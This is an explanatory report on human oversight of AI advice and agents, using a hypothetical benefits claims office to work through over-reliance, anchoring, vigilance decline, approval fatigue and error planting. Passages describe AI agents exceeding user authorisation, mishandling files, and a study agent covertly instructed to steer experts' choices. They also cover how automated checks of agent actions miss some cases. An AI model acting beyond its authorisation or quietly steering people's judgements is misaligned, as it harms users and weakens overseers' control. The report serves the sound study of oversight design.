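On the photographs where the software did better, both bonuses made people much less willing to accept its answer. Holstein and colleagues call this under-reliance, yet accuracy on these photographs rose. Copying probably explains part of this discrepancy, because a person who clicks "solve" and then enters the software's answer counts as rejecting advice they followed. A manager who wants to measure under-reliance should therefore count how often people decide wrongly after a correct recommendation, not how often they click the accept button.

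The wish to save effort cannot produce under-reliance. Without a bonus, the threshold in the acceptance condition is never higher than P_H, so someone with accurate beliefs will always accept software that is more accurate than they are. If people reject better advice, either the rewards favour independence too strongly, or they misjudge the software or themselves, or they care about something the model leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues gave overconfidence as the main explanation in the fact-checking experiment.

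Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases, the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored far higher if they had simply adopted its answers, but a score on prepared cases is weak evidence of how safe this would be with patients.

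### Explanations that save work and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a recommendation easier to check, which lowers λ. Yet in most early experiments explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and in some, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the explanations in those experiments saved hardly any work. In a reading test, for example, reading the software's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

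They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, and did so more when they were easier to follow. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money, as the acceptance condition predicts. In the last study, people put a higher cash value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

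A route through a maze is easy to verify, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. Language models often give a different kind of explanation, a fluent argument for the recommendation. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington studied such arguments by asking 228 experienced evaluators to screen real entries to a competition for social projects. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

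Recommendations without a rationale improved evaluators' decisions, as measured against those of an independent expert panel. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions. This increase was largest for advice to reject a project, and evaluators turned down more projects that the panel would have accepted. The researchers concluded that evaluators relied on the rationale instead of checking the advice. An expert panel can be wrong, so some of these rejections may have been reasonable disagreements.

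The maze studies and the competition are compatible if what matters is whether an explanation gives people something to verify. In the claims office, "Refuse: declared income is above the limit, see the March payslip" tells a caseworker which document to open. Three well-written paragraphs about the claimant's circumstances take time to read and may contain nothing to compare with the file. But a caseworker who opens only the March payslip won't notice that the April one is missing, so the office can't assume that shorter checks will still be right 92% of the time.

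People may also choose not to look at an explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants more often overrode the most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. A reward for right answers may therefore lead people to check the parts of a decision that affect their pay and avoid learning about the rest. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

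### Trust, anchors and the wrong test

The acceptance condition uses the true probabilities, but people act on what they believe. A caseworker who has heard that the software is right 95% of the time might apply this figure to the 300 least certain claims. Checking would then seem pointless even if it took no effort, because the caseworker's own accuracy is only 92%. This caseworker would need a bonus of more than 0.28 to check, nearly three times what a well-informed colleague needs. Telling the caseworker that 40 of these 300 recommendations are wrong would be much cheaper than paying that bonus.

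Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested trust when checking took almost no effort. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers believed the proposed mark came from a colleague, and half believed it came from an AI. It was always wrong, because some teachers saw four right answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw one, which deserved 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

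When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

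A teacher could find the fair mark by counting ticks, so the effort of checking explains little of this. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, and estimate that the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated ability after giving their marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague, whether its mark was too low or too high.

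The study does not show under-reliance, although its teachers were lukewarm about letting AI grade. Both proposed marks were wrong, so a teacher who rejected one was right to do so. In both this study and the competition study, people deferred most to software when its advice was unfavourable to the person they were judging. In a benefits office, that would mean letting wrongful refusals stand.

Even teachers who believed that a colleague had given the low mark still gave marks well below the fair one. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers in general anchored strongly on the mark they were shown. Anchoring is the tendency to keep one's judgement close to a number or answer one has already seen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also uses anchoring to explain a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial decisions in criminal cases. Participants who saw an algorithm's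 risk score with the case file were no more accurate than those who saw only the file, and in some conditions the score widened the racial gap in their decisions. The paper also describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there.

People can also work hard on a check that could not have found the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. Paying them to try harder might just have produced more of the same tests. A caseworker who carefully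 rereads the claim form will not find a mistake that shows up only in the tax records, so the office needs to specify which records to check.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

Experienced professionals also follow an AI's lead. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) had 50 specialists in causal inference work with the company's coding agent for about an hour. The specialists had to estimate how much a fictional farming cooperative gained from an advice service for its members, and recommend either expanding the service or closing it.

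The analysis included four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the specialist could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

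Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of these decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The acceptance condition predicts most of this. If two options are equally defensible, the specialist loses no accuracy by taking the agent's, and any effort saved is reason enough to take it. Because neither option was wrong, the result is not evidence of over-reliance. Participants also had good reason to value the agent's help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

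Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. Effort is a less convincing explanation for this result. The participants may have found the agent's arguments persuasive or gone along to avoid a discussion, and Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell which.

The evidence that the agent changed the final advice to the cooperative is weaker. Its lean on the recommendation made a difference of 17 points, which could be chance. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The study covered one task and one agent, which was instructed to push for an option. Agents in ordinary use may push less. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their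 analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

The result still matters for an office that relies on people to disagree. As discussed earlier, a second caseworker's opinion reduced mistakes only because the two erred independently. If five caseworkers hear the same arguments from the same program, they may agree for that reason alone, and none of them may remember where the arguments came from.

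### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common remedy is to have people record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation. By the time caseworkers see the recommendation, they have already made the effort to check, so accepting it no longer saves them any. The threshold for accepting rises from 0.82 to 0.92, the caseworker's own accuracy, and the office doesn't have to pay a bonus. The remedy fails if caseworkers enter a quick guess to see the software's answer sooner.

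It also does not stop them from giving way afterwards. If the mistakes of caseworkers and software are independent, the two will disagree on about 58 of the 300 claims, and the caseworker will be right on about 37 of these. Let s be the share of disagreements in which the caseworker gives way, without being able to tell which of them is right. Then

mistakes among the 300 claims = 24 + 16 × s

A caseworker who never gives way to the software makes 24 mistakes, and one who always does makes 40, the same as the software. Caseworkers who give way half the time would make 32, which would bring the office total to 42. To stay within the limit of 40, they must keep their own answer in at least 62.5% of disagreements. The specialists in the Anthropic study gave way far too readily for a manager to assume this, although they were choosing between equally defensible options.

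The direct evidence for the remedy is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think for themselves, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. These reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice, and participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In a trial on heart sounds, discussed later, making a first judgement did not help. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting a system, but notes that nobody has shown this to improve patients' outcomes.

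Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats this and similar findings as early signals, because they come from single studies or from designs with important limits. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The nudges target automation bias, the habit of following a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Another option is for the agent to give the strongest arguments for both sides, which IT之家 reports as one of the suggestions from Herdagdelen and colleagues.

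The claims office can avoid much of the difficulty by never showing caseworkers the software's answer on the 300 uncertain claims. They then have no answer to copy or anchor on, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that the office would lose little accuracy. But each check would still take as much work, and a caseworker could still skim a file for two minutes and guess. Each of the five also has 60 files to check a day, so fatigue may lower the 92% too.

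## Spreading reviewers' attention over many decisions

A caseworker may check the sixtieth file of the day less carefully than the first. If the claims office's caseworkers are right on 92% of their files in the morning and 88% in the afternoon, they average 90%, the lowest accuracy that meets the office's standard. The manager therefore has to budget the caseworkers' attention as well as their 1,800 minutes, and some checks are not worth the attention they take.

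### When review removes more mistakes than it adds

In a group of cases, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of these that reviewers catch, and f the share of right recommendations that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

h × p > f × (1 − p)

The office's 700 most confident cases contain 10 errors, so p is about 1.4%. Suppose caseworkers take a quick look at each case, catch 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the right answers. They would remove 3 errors and add about 7, because 690 of the answers were right. The same quick look at the 300 least certain cases would remove 12 errors and add fewer than 3. Reviewing the confident cases reduces the total number of errors only if caseworkers are more than 69 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, compared with 6.5 times for the uncertain cases.

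Quick looks also take time from full checks. At one minute each, 700 quick looks would take the time of 117 full checks, and skipping those checks would add about six mistakes. With the four mistakes from the quick looks themselves, the office would make about 44 mistakes a day and miss its standard.

Experts sometimes overturn correct answers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of the 45, an AI acting as first reader had correctly marked the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the mark.

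If some mistakes do more harm than others, the manager has to multiply each side of the condition by the harm its mistakes do. Suppose the 700 confident recommendations consist of 200 refusals and 500 awards, with five errors in each group. Suppose also that a wrongful refusal does 10 points of harm and an overpayment does 1.

| Caseworkers review | Errors removed | Errors added | Harm avoided | Harm caused |
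|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 refusals | 1.5 | 1.95 | 15 | 1.95 |
| 500 awards | 1.5 | 4.95 | 1.5 | 49.5 |

Reviewing the refusals adds slightly more mistakes than it removes but avoids far more harm than it causes. Reviewing the awards adds more mistakes than it removes and causes more harm than it avoids, because every correct award that a caseworker overturns becomes a wrongful refusal. Reviewing only the refusals would still displace 33 full checks. If half of the resulting mistakes were wrongful refusals, they would do about 10 points of harm and cancel most of the gain.

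### Attention falls with time on the task

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews vigilance research since the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of its hand. They missed more signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or information about their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention made no difference. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

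Researchers disagree about what declines when observers tire. Observers may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one. The table shows why this difference matters to an office by applying three invented pairs of rates to the 300 least certain cases, assuming that caseworkers review the software's answers.

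| Caseworker | h | f | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 32 | 26 |
| Tired and more cautious about overturning | 60% | 3% | 24 | 8 |
| Tired and worse at telling right from wrong | 60% | 10% | 24 | 26 |

Both tired caseworkers catch the same number of errors. On balance, the cautious one does more good than the fresh caseworker, who overturned too many right answers. The other tired caseworker does slight harm. A manager who counts only the errors caught would see no difference between the two tired caseworkers.

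In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to caution, and Jane Mackworth and a colleague attributed it to a real loss of discrimination. Later critics pointed out that caution can look like lost discrimination when observers already raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. Periods when people stop looking can have a similar effect. Klein and Feltmate accept both criticisms but reject the conclusion that discrimination never declines, and they doubt that a single explanation will cover every task.

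Most of these experiments used brief signals on a monotonous display. Reading a benefit file for six minutes is more varied work, so the manager cannot assume that caseworkers will tire at the same rate.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as searching luggage X-rays for weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

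In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People wanted much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare (a Hedges' g of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Signs of publication bias suggest the true effect is smaller. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

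This caution is partly sensible. If only 1.4% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who wants the fewest mistakes should overturn one only on strong evidence. Caution becomes a problem when a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as when the reviewer is looking for cancers or bombs. It may also not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

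Many attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, such as showing people which parts of the picture they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed.

Becker and colleagues had more success with extra trials that contained known targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Scattering 50 such trials among 250 ordinary ones, or inserting a block of 50 trials, half with targets, helped the students find more of the rare targets. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones. An office that planted files with missing payslips might therefore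 get better at finding missing payslips but not false addresses. To match the rate of the scattered trials, it would have to make one file in six a plant.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested earlier, only bursts of common targets improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. The difference matters for the office's confident cases, where a small increase in f would outweigh a large increase in h.

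Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect stronger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, which teaches people not to expect one. A manager could instead tell caseworkers about the errors they missed, without exaggerating. In a mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

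The claims office partly avoids this problem by having caseworkers decide the uncertain claims without seeing the software's answer. They choose between an award and a refusal, both of which may be common, instead of searching for a rare mistake.

### Approval as a reflex

Railways have long used devices that make train drivers press a pedal or acknowledge a signal from time to time to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they keep doing it after their attention has dropped. Reviewers who have approved many requests can likewise start pressing the approval button automatically, without looking closely at each request, a tendency called approval fatigue.

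*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may repeatedly approve software's requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A high approval rate therefore does not show that they trust the software. It does not prove carelessness either, since most requests may be harmless.

Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

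### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026 the company introduced a mode that sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed under a narrow rule.
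2. Changes to files within the project go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A separate AI check judges everything else, including most commands.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

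In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic said the check was a large improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably a step back for those who reviewed every action carefully.

Few people may belong to the second group. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the approval rate as 97% and described an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

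The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so using both the testers and the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

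Independent evidence also suggests that people review actions less carefully than results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than others. Knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make them careful, though the survey cannot show why.

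### Approving each step or stepping in

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than a person can follow, and its constant requests dull the person's attention. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice and gradually becomes worse at judging that work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

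Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, which will make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence largely from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and nobody has yet demonstrated the feedback loop in agents. Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. This difference explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Claude Code's users, at least, have plenty of exposure to agents, since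 they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

The opposing view is that experienced users supervise differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring them to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

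The interruption figures only weakly support this conclusion. The Decoder interpreted the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. An agent that runs without approval can also do more in a single turn, so there may be more to interrupt in each turn. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These reasons show that users steer the agent, but provide little evidence about whether they would notice a dangerous action.

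Watching for a rare failure is also the task that Mackworth's observers did badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often missed hidden defects readily noticed when an agent's code visibly failed. Stepping in when needed therefore suits work in which failures are visible. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a wrongful refusal of a benefit looks just like a correct one.

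Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act freely within limits and reviewing whole units of work instead of approving every step. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether people who seldom intervene will stay able to do so. To preserve these skills, they suggest that people regularly do some of the work without AI, as the claims office's caseworkers already do on the uncertain cases.

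### What a designer can change

The simplest way to save reviewers' attention is to ask for it less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first C requests perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When C was 25 and there were 125 possible actions, the best policy sent 64% of them to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the result shows only that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far more generous than the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early on.

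Asking less often leaves some actions unreviewed, and people tend to grant permissions that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for commands, and nearly all of those users had allowed almost any command to run. Even a narrow permission can fail because it may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out.

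Sorting requests by stakes and reversibility lets reviewers see only those that matter most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, so a person asked about just those would see eight requests per 1,000 actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the responses about what would justify more autonomy called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. But sorting depends on recognising which actions are dangerous, and a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful action. Formal reversibility may not be enough either, because a claimant who successfully appeals against a refusal may already have missed a rent payment.

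For the most serious decisions, a designer can ask reviewers for more than a click. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's tool for building agents separates simple confirmation from cases in which a person has to change the details or supply more information before the agent acts. Changing or adding information is harder to do by reflex, but it takes longer, so it makes sense only for a few requests.

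Checking a random sample takes little time and can reveal that the software has changed, but it catches few individual errors. If caseworkers fully checked 10 of the office's 700 confident cases each day, they would find an error about once a week. If a faulty update raised the error rate in this group to 10%, the first day's sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one error.

Batching lets people judge related actions together. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they look at plans more closely, although some of those rejections were probably just a way to revise the plan. But the agent may not follow the plan, and people who review a batch after the work is finished are too late to stop an irreversible action. They can also miss one bad item in a long batch of good ones.

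Rotation and breaks address fatigue directly, but they have to be frequent. Swapping tasks at lunchtime would come hours after most of the decline that Mackworth and others measured. If each caseworker took five minutes off after every 30 minutes of work, the office would complete about 257 full checks instead of 300. It would still make no more mistakes overall if the breaks raised the caseworkers' accuracy from 92% to about 93%. Shorter breaks may be enough, since Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotation takes less time away from work than breaks do, but each person has to be competent at more than one task.

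Automatic checks do not tire and can examine every case. They are most useful when they draw on information the original software did not use. But they can miss whole types of error, and people may become less careful if they assume the checks have caught everything. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An automatic check can also find the cases that deserve a person's attention. Suppose the claims office checks its 700 confident cases against tax records and flags 20, which include five of the ten errors. One in four flagged cases is wrong, compared with one in 70 of all the confident cases. Caseworkers who decided these 20 cases independently would make 1.6 mistakes on average, against the software's five. They would check 20 fewer uncertain cases, which would add about one mistake there, so the office's total would fall from 34 to about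 32.

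## Testing whether people and software together meet the standard

The claims office would make 34 mistakes a day if caseworkers are right on 92% of the uncertain claims and those claims include 40 of the software's 50 errors. Either figure could be wrong or change, so the manager has to measure the office's actual results and decide beforehand what to compare them with.

### What to compare the result with

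*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two definitions of successful oversight. The people and the software together should do better than the software alone, or at least no worse than the people alone. An office with a standard needs to make both comparisons and also check the combined performance against that standard.

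If the claims office made 45 mistakes a day, it would make fewer than the software alone (50) or the caseworkers alone (80) but still exceed its limit of 40. An office can also meet its limit while making more mistakes than its software would alone. The improved software described earlier makes only 20 mistakes a day by itself, but an office that used it and still handed 300 claims to caseworkers would make 28.

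People and software together can do worse than either alone. On the 300 uncertain claims, the software makes 40 mistakes and caseworkers deciding without it make 24. Suppose caseworkers review the software's recommendations, correcting 20 of its 40 mistakes but overturning 23 of its 260 correct recommendations. That leaves 20 mistakes and adds 23, for a total of 43.

An office also needs to measure the software's own score regularly. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests for job candidates who are allowed to use AI. Their "AI floor" is the score a candidate can get with the least effort, such as by submitting the AI's answer unread. They advise testers to estimate it again whenever the model changes. For an office, the equivalent floor is the score it would get if everyone always pressed "accept".

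### Physicians and failing software

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when software gets worse while people are relying on it. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was a working AI system. They had read that it was 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that their accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and zero in the next three. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a fault.

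Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. Their initial answers showed how well people did without help.

| Block | Software right | People with software right | Comparison they failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% | Software alone |
| 2 | 60% | Between the software and people alone | People alone |
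| 3 | 50% | Between the software and people alone | People alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% | People alone |

The participants and software together would have failed a hospital's requirement to beat the software alone in the first block, and a requirement to match unaided physicians in every later block. The participants corrected some of the software's mistakes, since they scored 58.3% when it was always wrong, but they would have done better without it.

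People who answered before seeing the recommendation did about as well overall as those who saw it first, but in the last block they scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for the other group. Unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly, so those who answered first must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the software had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their initial answers dropped sooner than their trust, which Schlicker and colleagues tentatively interpret as a sign that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the software.

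The paper also lists several limits. More than a third of the participants were students, and everyone worked in a quiet room on one task, without a patient or other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. In the last block, nobody can separate the effect of wrong recommendations from that of mismatched pictures. Real faults may be subtler or come and go, and busy physicians would have less time to spot them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how often physicians miss faults in practice, but good evidence that an employer can't assume physicians will notice them.

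### Measuring how well reviewers tell right from wrong

An accuracy figure does not explain why reviewers fail. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend signal detection theory, which separates how well reviewers distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones (their sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they overturn one (their threshold, c). Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that they overturn and F the share of right ones. Then

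d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose caseworkers reviewing the 300 uncertain claims catch 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations and overturn 12 of the 260 right ones. They miss 12 errors and add 12, so 24 remain. H is 70% and F is 4.6%, so d′ is 0.52 + 1.68 = 2.2. The table compares these caseworkers with three other invented groups.

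| Reviewers | Wrong ones caught (of 40) | Right ones overturned (of 260) | Errors left | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 28 | 12 | 24 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Cautious | 19 | 3 | 24 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Quick to overturn | 34 | 30 | 36 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Less able | 24 | 26 | 42 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The balanced and cautious reviewers are equally sensitive and leave the same number of errors, but the cautious ones let through 21 wrong recommendations and the balanced ones 12. If most of those 21 are wrongful refusals, the manager should ask for a lower threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the distinction between sensitivity and threshold to AI tools, because a tool can shift people's thresholds without changing their overall accuracy.

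The less able reviewers need better information, more time or more training. If the bell-curve model holds, they would leave about 33 errors even at the best threshold. With the ten errors among the confident claims, the office would make about 43 errors and miss its standard. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 2.2 could get down to about 23 errors.

The manager should score the final decision, because reviewers may notice a mistake and not correct it. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, asked experts how far they agreed with the system's outputs. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after wrong outputs (21%) than after correct ones (17%).

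### Planting errors

To calculate H, the manager has to know which recommendations were wrong, and ordinary work seldom reveals this. It also reveals little about the reviewer, because someone who accepts everything will be right on 87% of the uncertain claims. Peh and colleagues show that a floor of this kind multiplies the information each case gives about a person by

1 − floor / P

where P is that person's chance of being right. With a floor of 0.87 and P at 0.92, the result is about 0.06. A hundred ordinary claims then reveal roughly as much about the reviewer as six claims on which blind acceptance always fails.

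Blind acceptance does always fail on a planted error. The manager takes a claim with a known answer, attaches a wrong recommendation and slips it in among the real files. If caseworkers catch 70 out of 100, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09

so the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. With 25 planted errors the margin would be 18 points, and halving it from nine points would take 400. At five a day, 100 planted errors take 20 working days and displace five full checks a day, which adds about one real mistake every four days. The manager also has to plant some correct recommendations, or caseworkers may learn that any odd-looking file is wrong. In the office's own design, where caseworkers never see the software's answer, the planted files simply carry no recommendation.

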